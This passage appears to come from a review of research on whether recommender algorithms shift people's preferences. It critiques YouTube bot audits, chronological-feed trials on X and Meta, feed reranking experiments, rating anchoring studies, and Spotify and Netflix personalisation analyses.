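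The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research firm Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. From the 4,583 who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, the researchers took 24,871 sequences of 120 videos. They selected 125 of these for the main experiment. In 32, the news videos were almost entirely centrist, and the other 93 came from a group in which they were mostly far-right. The far-right group made up only about 1% of the sequences, so a random sample would have contained very few of them.

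Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos of a person's sequence, which gave YouTube the same evidence about each. For the next 60 videos, a control bot continued with what the person had really watched. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations:

- the top video in the sidebar, labelled "up next"
- a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

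The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with scores near zero for neutral content and higher scores for content further to the right. They then calculated

user's preference = control bot's score − rule-following bot's score

In principle, the control bot's viewing reflects both the person's choices and the recommendations, while the other bots' reflects only the recommendations. Subtracting another bot's average from the control bot's should therefore leave the contribution of the person's preference. If the control bot averages 0.15 and the up-next bot 0.05, the person's preference accounts for 0.10. A negative result would mean the recommendations were more partisan than the person's own viewing.

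In a regression that allowed for the person's history, the basic gap was 0.029 for the up-next rule, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for random homepage videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to this gap, so 30 of them would add between 0.06 and 0.09. Bots that followed recommendations therefore watched less partisan material than the people they had copied, especially when those people watched a lot of far-right content. The gap neither grew nor shrank over the 60 videos, which counts against the idea that following recommendations leads steadily to more extreme material. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results for far-left viewers and for bots that subscribed to the person's favourite channels.

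Hosseinmardi and colleagues also examined bursts, in which someone watches several far-right videos close together. Earlier work had found that people tend to watch more partisan content after a burst, possibly because YouTube overreacts by recommending more of it. But after bursts of three or four videos, the gap between the person's viewing and that of the rule-following bots was wider than usual. The researchers conclude that a burst signals a change in the person's preferences. The data do suggest that the later viewing went beyond what YouTube was recommending, but they don't show what started the burst, and without a same-options test they can't show that a preference changed.

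A separate experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user starts watching different videos. Bots replayed 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within roughly 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average score also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history delayed the change.

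The researchers list several limits. The results don't apply to the years before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm in a way that it said cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The panel excludes phones. The bots also got through several months of viewing in two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to the same videos watched at a normal pace.

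### Whether the subtraction isolates the user's preferences

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that since 2019 what users watch on YouTube has depended mainly on their own preferences, and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect. Their measurements are a good answer to the narrow question of whether someone with a given viewing history would watch more partisan videos by following recommendations than by carrying on as before. The wider conclusion has two problems.

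One problem is that the subtraction assumes the person's viewing is independent of YouTube's recommendations. The panel members could see recommendations throughout the recording period, and many had presumably used YouTube for years before it. Suppose a man would spend 10% of his viewing time on far-right videos without recommendations, but years of recommendations have raised this to 40%. His control bot spends 40% of its viewing time on these videos, and a rule-following bot spends 25%. The subtraction counts the 15-point difference as his preference, so the recommender appears to moderate his viewing, even though earlier recommendations caused 30 of his 40 points.

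The paper says that preferences and the recommender influence each other in a feedback loop, but later describes users' preferences as "exogenous", meaning that they come from outside the system. The experiment assumes this and doesn't test it. A replay starts with the person's existing tastes, so it can't show how those tastes formed.

The experiment also lacks a non-personalised baseline. A bot that follows recommendations by rule still receives personalised ones, because it has just viewed 60 of someone's videos and YouTube chooses recommendations accordingly. Even the random rules pick from a personalised list. The experiment therefore compares a person's choices with a personalised recommender, instead of making the comparison at issue here, between personalised and non-personalised recommenders.

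These comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose that 40% of the videos a viewer watches are far-right, compared with 25% of the viewer's recommendations and 5% of a new user's. The viewer's recommendations are more moderate than what they watch, but five times as partisan as the new user's. The forgetting experiment suggests that something like this happens on YouTube. Bots that kept watching far-right videos continued to get partisan recommendations in the sidebar, while those that switched soon got the same recommendations as a centrist. YouTube therefore gave far-right viewers more partisan recommendations than it gave centrists, but less partisan ones than the videos the far-right viewers watched.

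Describing the recommendations as "moderate" also reveals little about the algorithm when the viewer is extreme. Most YouTube videos have nothing to do with politics, so videos drawn at random from the site would also be less partisan than a heavy far-right viewer's choices, and by a wider margin for more partisan viewers.

Researchers could add the missing baseline with a small change to the design. One bot would replay a person's history, another would start with no history, and both would then follow the up-next rule. The difference between what the two bots watch would measure how much personalisation changes viewing under that rule, but it would not measure preferences.

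No published reply to the paper appears to raise these points. Efstratiou and colleagues discuss the design favourably, as one answer to the complaint that audits ignore what users want. Their own approach includes a baseline feed, but they present their work as describing what users experience and don't claim to separate the algorithm's effect from users' preferences.

### Exposure without preferences

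A sock puppet has no preferences for recommendations to change. Even Morosini's AI agents, which react to every post, follow the same instructions throughout. This is an advantage when auditing a feed, because a change in the feed can't be due to a change in the user's tastes. It also means these audits can measure only exposure, meaning what the platform shows to an account that behaves in a certain way.

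The audit in Kyrgyzstan illustrates the gap between exposure and preference. In earlier fieldwork, members of the same team spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek. Many of the children preferred Russian to Kyrgyz, and parents blamed YouTube. Of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watching, 70 were in Russian.

The audit supported part of the parents' suspicion. YouTube recommended mainly non-Kyrgyz videos to puppets that behaved like Kyrgyz children. Puppets that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations while browsing than new accounts did, so showing an interest in Kyrgyz seemed to reduce recommendations in the language. If a child already wants Kyrgyz cartoons, YouTube is failing to satisfy that preference.

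The children might have come to prefer Russian without YouTube. Some of their parents speak mostly Russian to them at home, and many adults in Bishkek regard the language as necessary for a good career. To find out whether YouTube contributed, researchers would have to change what real children see for a while, then give them a same-options test with videos in both languages.

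## Trials that switch people to a chronological or altered feed

In several large trials, researchers gave real users different feeds and later asked them all the same questions about politics. Some trials replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, while others changed which posts the ranked feed favoured.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a trial they ran in summer 2023 without X's involvement. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one and paid $2.50 to each person who stayed on it and answered a final survey. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people did so.

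Before the trial, 3,759 of these people (76%) used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 (24%) used the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random regardless of prior use, so about half of each group had to switch. The trial therefore amounts to two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. In each, the researchers compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

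| Outcome at the end | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority given to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
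| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority given to Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share of participants who found the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points. The true effects could be anywhere from under 1 point to about 9 or 10. Switching the algorithm off moved each outcome in the table by 1 point or less, which chance could easily produce. This comparison had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

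The researchers estimate both effects with one equation:

Y = α + β₁(began chronological, assigned ranked) + β₂(began ranked, assigned chronological) + β₃(began ranked)

Each bracket is 1 for people who fit its description and 0 for everyone else. For policy priorities, the table gives α = 37.8, β₁ = 4.7, β₂ ≈ 1 and β₃ = 5.5. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, β₂ would be −4.7.

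The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). Switching it off moved people 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other.

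A browser extension saved the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Audits of X have found a tilt in the same direction. The ranked feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). Both feeds had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, so the extra conservative posts may have mattered most to people already receptive to them.

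These results don't show that anyone designed the algorithm to change opinions. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. In this period the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. Gauthier and colleagues point out that such effects also depend on what a platform's owner wants. The trial measured only the result, so it can't separate the two explanations.

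### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect lasts because users start following accounts they find in the ranked feed, and still see those accounts' posts after switching to the chronological feed.

To test this, the researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share who followed at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. It also led them to follow more political activists, and the entire increase was in conservative ones. Among those who began on the ranked feed, switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

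Seven weeks of personalised ranking also changed people's chronological feeds, which is the most important finding for anyone choosing a baseline. The extension saved these feeds even for people who were using the ranked feed. At the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who had never switched. There was no such difference before the trial.

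If people have already used a ranked feed, a chronological baseline carries over the algorithm's earlier influence and can hide it. Suppose a woman's support for some policy was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 when she joined X, and the algorithm gradually raised it to 48 by introducing her to accounts that she now follows. In a trial, she then switches to the chronological feed for seven weeks. She still sees those accounts, and her support stays at 48. A similar woman who keeps the ranked feed also stays at 48. The trial finds no difference between them, although the algorithm had raised both women's support by 8 points.

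This explanation fits the results, but people may instead keep an opinion once they have formed it, whatever their feed shows them next. The trial can't rule this out, because it didn't track anyone who switched the algorithm on and later off. The evidence that people keep following the same accounts after the algorithm is switched off comes from people who had used the ranked feed before the trial, and nobody knows which accounts they would have followed without it.

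A longer trial could separate the two explanations. Researchers could switch chronological users to the ranked feed for seven weeks, return them to the chronological feed, and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the users. If the changed opinions faded only in that half, the new follows were sustaining them; if they lasted in both halves, the follows were not needed. In either case the algorithm's effect would outlast its use, so a trial that only switches the algorithm off could miss the effect.

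### People who had already turned the algorithm off

The evidence that the algorithm changes opinions comes entirely from the 24% who began on the chronological feed. They had chosen it, since X gives people the ranked feed unless they change the setting. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to be white (82% against 77%) and more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for serious news. The asymmetry could therefore arise because they were easier to influence than the people who began on the ranked feed.

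Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. They weighted participants so that the two groups' background characteristics matched, and the asymmetry remained. They also used each person's background to predict which feed they would have chosen. The predicted choice made no significant difference to the effects, but the actual choice did. These checks make age, education and the other measured characteristics unlikely explanations, but they can't rule out unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to the ranked one.

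In the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up with policy priorities and views of Zelensky very close to those of people who had used it all along. This is the expected result if the algorithm's influence builds up within weeks and then persists. But it is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each group, because the experiment didn't randomise which feed people started on. The long-term users may have been more conservative on these questions before they saw a ranked feed.

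The algorithm had probably influenced the chronological users too. Many had presumably used the default feed before changing the setting, and they may have started following some accounts then. If so, the estimates measure the effect of renewed exposure, which could be smaller than the effect on a new user.

Participants could also ignore their instructions. In the final survey, 85% said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of the extension's users were on the right setting when it ran. The main estimates compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect. The study's correction for this assumes that the other 15% used the wrong feed throughout. Under that assumption, assignment changed the share of people on the ranked feed by about 71 percentage points (85.4 minus 14.6), so an effect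 of 4.7 points across all participants corresponds to about 6.6 points among those who complied.

Non-compliance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry. It could hide an equally large effect of switching the algorithm off only if nearly everyone told to switch it off had ignored the instruction. But their feeds contained noticeably more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, which shows that many followed it.

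### Whether opinions on events are preferences

The ranking of policy areas comes closest to measuring a preference shift. Everyone chose from the same list, so different options can't explain a difference between the groups. The difference may still reflect what was on people's minds, since someone who has just read ten posts about crime may rank it higher without caring more about it in the long term. Participants answered the survey while still using their assigned feeds, whereas Google's trials of search advertisements ended with a period in which everyone got the same treatment. A second survey, some weeks after everyone had returned to the same kind of feed, would have shown whether the new priorities lasted.

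Views about Trump's prosecution or Zelensky are less like preferences, because they depend partly on beliefs about facts. A voter might want corrupt politicians punished both before and after the experiment, but come to think that these investigations were unfair. The feed would then have changed the voter's beliefs but not what the voter wants, though such a change can still have serious consequences because people act on their beliefs.

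Following an account is a choice, but it fails the same-options condition because people with the ranked feed saw more conservative accounts that they didn't yet follow. Some of these people may have followed accounts they would have liked just as much before the trial.

Party identification, probably the survey's closest measure of a settled political preference, didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. That is possible, but the trial offers no evidence for it. Its results support a narrower claim, that a personalised feed can change what people say the government should deal with first and how they judge events in the news.

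### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The best-known trial of a chronological feed found no change in political attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which was run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The researchers could therefore change people's feeds directly instead of paying them to change a setting. They randomly gave some users a chronological feed and left a control group with the ordinary ranked one. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton SPIA, the school where Guess worked.

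The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms and changed what they saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or participation.

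The control group kept the platforms' default ranked feed, so this trial tested only the effect of switching ranking off. The half of the X trial that tested the same change also found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the result on Meta's platforms can be partly explained by people continuing to follow accounts the algorithm led them to. This is plausible but untested there, since Guess and colleagues had no group that began without the algorithm. The explanation may also fit Facebook less well, because people there see many posts from friends and relatives, whom they are less likely to have found through a recommendation.

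The result has other possible explanations. Three months may be too short to change attitudes, especially in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. People in the chronological group could also see posts that their friends had found in ranked feeds and shared. According to Iyer, people who lost the ranked feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them replaced one recommender with another.

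The trial could also have missed an effect large enough to matter. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* reviews this trial and two others that Meta ran alongside it, and puts their effects on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations after about six weeks. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over the last 40 years, or about 0.03 a year, so an effect just below that limit would equal roughly a year of the national trend, produced in six weeks by a change to one app. The article concludes that the trials were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation, though it gives other reasons to doubt that social media has done so.

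### Changes to Facebook's algorithm during the trial

Meta changed the ranked feed, which was the control condition in Guess and colleagues' trial, while the trial was running. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures.

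The original trial found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which could suggest that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to track how often users saw news from reliable and unreliable outlets. They found that unreliable outlets' share of views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021 than at other times. They conclude that a considerable part of the 40.9% difference may come from the temporary measures rather than the usual algorithm.

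They acknowledge that their definition of untrustworthy news differs from the trial's, and that the period they identify overlaps with only part of the trial. A surge of rumours around the election could also have affected their estimate. Meta has not published the timing or effects of most of the measures, so outsiders can't settle the question.

The criticism applies more strongly to the finding about content than to the one about attitudes. Even if the emergency measures account for much of the gap in untrustworthy news, the two feeds still differed in many ways, and switching between them didn't change attitudes. But if the ranked feed was unusually mild in those weeks, the comparison could understate the effect of the ordinary ranked feed. A company can therefore change the measured effect of personalisation by altering either feed.

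Meta could not censor the results, and the academic researchers had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. An independent trial avoids this problem, but the platform can still change its algorithm unannounced. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have done so during their seven-week trial without their knowing.

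A trial's result can depend on when it is run, even if the algorithm stays the same. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed that shows people only leading accounts whose posts they have already shared. Engagement fell on average but rose in about a third of the months, so a trial run in one of those months would have shown an increase.

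### Partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers can avoid a platform's hidden changes by building their own version of it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website that imitated YouTube. They modified recommendations collected from YouTube to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that people fear. In a filter bubble someone sees mostly one side's views, and in a rabbit hole the videos become steadily more extreme. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views.

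More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. This is evidence against the claim that a single session of skewed recommendations can radicalise an ordinary viewer. It is only weak evidence about months of use, which most theories of preference shift concern. If each session shifted someone by a hundredth of what seven weeks of use could, an experiment of this size would not detect it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that there are practical limits to the effects that academic experiments can detect.

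The experiments also test slant rather than personalisation. The researchers set how partisan the recommendations were, so the results show how people respond to a skewed list, whether or not a real recommender would have shown it to them. Judging YouTube itself requires combining these results with audits of what it recommends.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones. Some researchers therefore leave the platform's ranking in place and change one kind of content.

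Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reordered participants' feeds on X without the company's help. (*Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.) Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence, and the researchers counted a post as polarising if it had at least four. The server returned the reordered feed about three seconds later.

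The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next week, in one experiment with 727 people, they moved polarising posts far down the feed for a random half, which cut that half's exposure by 91%. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, they added such posts and increased exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

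Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect equals three years or more of the national trend, but both estimates have wide margins of error that only just exclude zero. The altered feeds also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, so not many can have adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

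These people had used X's ranked feed before the trial, yet removing part of it changed their feelings within a week, so earlier exposure doesn't always hide an effect. This is probably because the extension demoted hostile posts from every account, including the ones people followed, whereas a chronological feed still shows hostile posts from those accounts. This difference could also explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation on the same platform.

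Reducing the share of posts from a user's own political side is a less precise change, and it seems to have less effect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, another study from the 2020 election, researchers cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The reduction had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation.

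The reranking trial's follow-up survey took place the day after the trial ended, so it can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the trial ran during a heated election season, among people whose feeds already contained a lot of politics. During the first three days, 32% of the posts they saw were political.

A larger trial answers part of the question about duration. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. It tested five ranking methods against the platforms' own. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, another also moved toxic posts down, and a third added news from credible sources. Averaged over the five methods, affective polarisation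 fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

Six months of treatment thus had no larger an effect than one week did in the earlier trial. The trials used different methods and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that such effects may level off even while the feed stays altered. Stray and colleagues suspect that participants had fully adjusted to the new feeds before they were measured. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the treatment, since people could still see unaltered feeds on their phones.

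The analysis excludes people who removed the extension within a week, and survey responses fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 3,739 in the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the ranking method affected who dropped out, so selective dropout is less likely to have produced a false result.

The effect is statistically significant, but the Meta trials could have missed an effect of about that size. The two sets of results therefore contradict each other less than the headlines "no effect" and "reduced polarisation" suggest, because both are compatible with a small effect.

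All these reranking trials compare one personalised feed with another. They show that a platform can change how people feel, and could reduce polarisation, by choosing different posts. They don't show how much personalisation has contributed, because nobody in them used a non-personalised feed.

### Whether people want what the ranked feed shows them

A feed can also fail people without changing them, by showing them things they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier proposed measuring a recommender's distance from natural preference shifts. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the top ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten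 most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The ranked tweets were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For politics, at least, the algorithm favoured what people engage with over what they say they want.

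The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a calmer but more one-sided feed, though the researchers had few civil posts from opponents to include because they chose from only about twenty tweets per person.

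The study by Milli and colleagues measures how well each feed serves the preferences people have on one day, so it can't detect a shift in those preferences, and a good score wouldn't rule one out. If years of angry posts had given a man a taste for them, he would say he wanted more, and the ranked feed would score well. Participants reported feeling worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. But they answered immediately after each tweet, and Milli and colleagues accept that the feelings may not last.

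They also point out that the algorithm can influence whom people follow, and therefore what the chronological feed contains, which the X trial later confirmed. Even a new user with no follows would not provide a clean baseline, because the algorithm may influence what people write. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write more of them, and readers will see them in either feed. A trial that assigns individual users to different feeds couldn't detect this shared effect, because both groups read posts by the same people.

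## Experiments on tastes and consumption

Tastes in entertainment are easier to test than political attitudes, because people can watch a programme and then say how much they liked it, and streaming companies record what huge numbers of people choose to play. But both ratings and choices can differ without any difference in taste.

### Ratings that follow the displayed prediction

Many services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these predictions pull people's own ratings towards them. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which someone making a judgement starts from a number they have just seen and adjusts it too little.

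In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers also showed most of them a fake prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5, that appeared to come from a recommender.

| When and how the prediction appeared | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
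| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, with a warning that the system was still in development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. The gap of 0.70 in the first row is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. The gap in the last row could be due to chance, so people seem to discount a prediction they have reason to doubt.

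Showing the prediction before viewing instead of afterwards made no significant difference to its effect on ratings. If a high prediction had made the episode more enjoyable, it should have had a larger effect when shown before viewing. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the prediction acts while people are deciding on a rating, which suggests that it changed the number they gave more than their enjoyment. The experiment ended with a survey instead of a choice of what to watch next, so it can't show whether people who saw the high prediction wanted more of the sitcom.

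The second experiment used a real recommender. Each of 197 people watched a programme they hadn't seen before, and the researchers showed them the system's true prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the true prediction when the display was too high and 0.12 below it when the display was too low. With an accurate display they averaged 0.13 above, almost the same as the 0.14 with no display, so anchoring distorted ratings mainly when the displayed prediction was wrong.

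In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers varied the size of the error in the displayed prediction. Each point added to the prediction raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 points on average. The effect varied widely between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly away from the prediction.

Later work by the same group supports the effect but suggests that it depends on how recommendations are presented. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) reported that graphical displays of a predicted rating reduce the bias more than numerical ones. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* tested ranked lists of recommended items, which are at least as common as predicted ratings. Across three laboratory experiments, the lists produced no discernible bias, whether they were personalised or showed the items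 that other people had rated highest. So the bias seems to come from the displayed number rather than from the recommendation itself.

Anchoring can still mislead a recommender that learns from ratings. Suppose a woman would rate a film 3 on her own, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If her rating shifts by 0.35 points for each point of error in the prediction, she gives the film 3.35. The system's error then appears to be 0.65 instead of 1, and the system learns from a rating that overstates how much she likes such films.

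Displaying predicted ratings can also distort a comparison with a baseline. If only the personalised version displays predictions, the groups' ratings may differ even if their tastes are the same. If the baseline displays other customers' average ratings instead, those can also bias the ratings people give. In another laboratory experiment, average ratings biased people's judgements about as much as personalised predictions did, so comparing two such versions could miss most of the bias.

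### Personalised and popular podcasts on Spotify

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually measure what people consume. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) compared two sets of podcast recommendations on Spotify in April and May 2019. The trial included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, a shelf near the top of the app's home page showed each user ten podcasts. In the personalised group, a neural network chose the podcasts using the person's music history and demographic details. The control group got the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same sex, age group and country, so even this baseline was slightly personalised.

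Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%, from a low base. About 6.5% of the personalised group played any podcast, compared with 4.8% of the control group. The whole increase came from people who would otherwise have played none. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts with personalisation.

To measure how varied each person's listening was, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

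H = −Σ s_c ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of a person's streams in category c, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is 0 for someone who plays only comedy and 0.69 for someone who splits their streams equally between comedy and news. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group, but listeners in that group differed more from one another.

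The 11.5% figure doesn't come from a purely randomised comparison, because personalisation changed who became a listener. Average entropy across everyone, counting non-listeners as zero, was 21% higher in the personalised group because more people were listening. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, using age, gender and length of membership to predict who those people were. They estimated a fall of 11.3%, which supports the narrowing but depends on those three characteristics capturing the relevant differences between listeners.

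The choice of baseline matters here too. Control listeners in the same demographic group all saw the same ten popular podcasts, which would tend to make their listening more alike. Compared with a shelf of randomly chosen podcasts, personalisation might not have increased the differences between listeners.

The trial also produced a possible sign of changed tastes. Streams that people started outside the home page, for example from the search page or their own library, rose by 10.5%, and each person's listening in those streams was 3.3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as evidence that personalised recommendations can affect what people look for on their own, and potentially their preferences. A simpler explanation is that people had to look elsewhere in the app for more episodes of a podcast they had found on the shelf, because the shelf disappeared as soon as they played or followed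 one. If they searched for the next episode, that stream would count as starting outside the home page even if their general tastes had not changed.

After the trial, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that people on average went back to the listening habits they would have had anyway. That explanation fits the first few weeks, when Spotify had temporarily removed the shelf. But in late May Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf, in a less prominent position. From then on, the gap could also have closed because the control group caught up with the personalised group. The two groups saw nearly the same number of podcast recommendations on the home page during this period, so unequal promotion doesn't explain the result, though the podcasts recommended to each group may have differed.

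The fading is still informative, because following more podcasts could have made the difference last, as following accounts may have done for political attitudes on X. Personalisation raised the number of podcasts followed from about 2.3 to 3.5 per hundred users but had little lasting effect on listening. Two weeks of recommendations for a new kind of content may be too little to form a habit. The trial was also too short to detect a gradual narrowing like the one Barlacchi and colleagues found in simulated users over time.

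### How the Netflix model treats past viewing

Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that Netflix would lose 12% of its engagement if it switched to popularity-based recommendations and 4% if it switched to matrix factorisation. They also estimated that targeting matters far more than exposure. These estimates come from a model of viewing choices, since nobody in the study received a non-personalised service. Whether the estimates reveal anything about preference shifts depends on how the model represents taste.

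Slightly simplified, the model gives title j the following value for person i on day t:

value = A_it·B_j + β_j (if the title is recommended) + chance

B_j is a list of numbers describing the title, which the model learns from people's choices. A_it is a matching list of the person's current preferences, and β_j is the boost from a recommendation. The researchers can separate the boost from the preferences because Netflix's recommender varies somewhat at random, so similar people get different recommendations.

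The researchers checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment with about a million users in each group. In each of eight groups, Netflix showed more titles of one kind, such as unscripted programmes, in place of others. When Netflix promotes a title less, some of the viewers it loses choose another title and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of where viewers went had a correlation of 0.86 with where they actually went. This is good evidence that the model can predict what people watch when recommendations change, but it doesn't test whether the recommendations changed anyone's taste.

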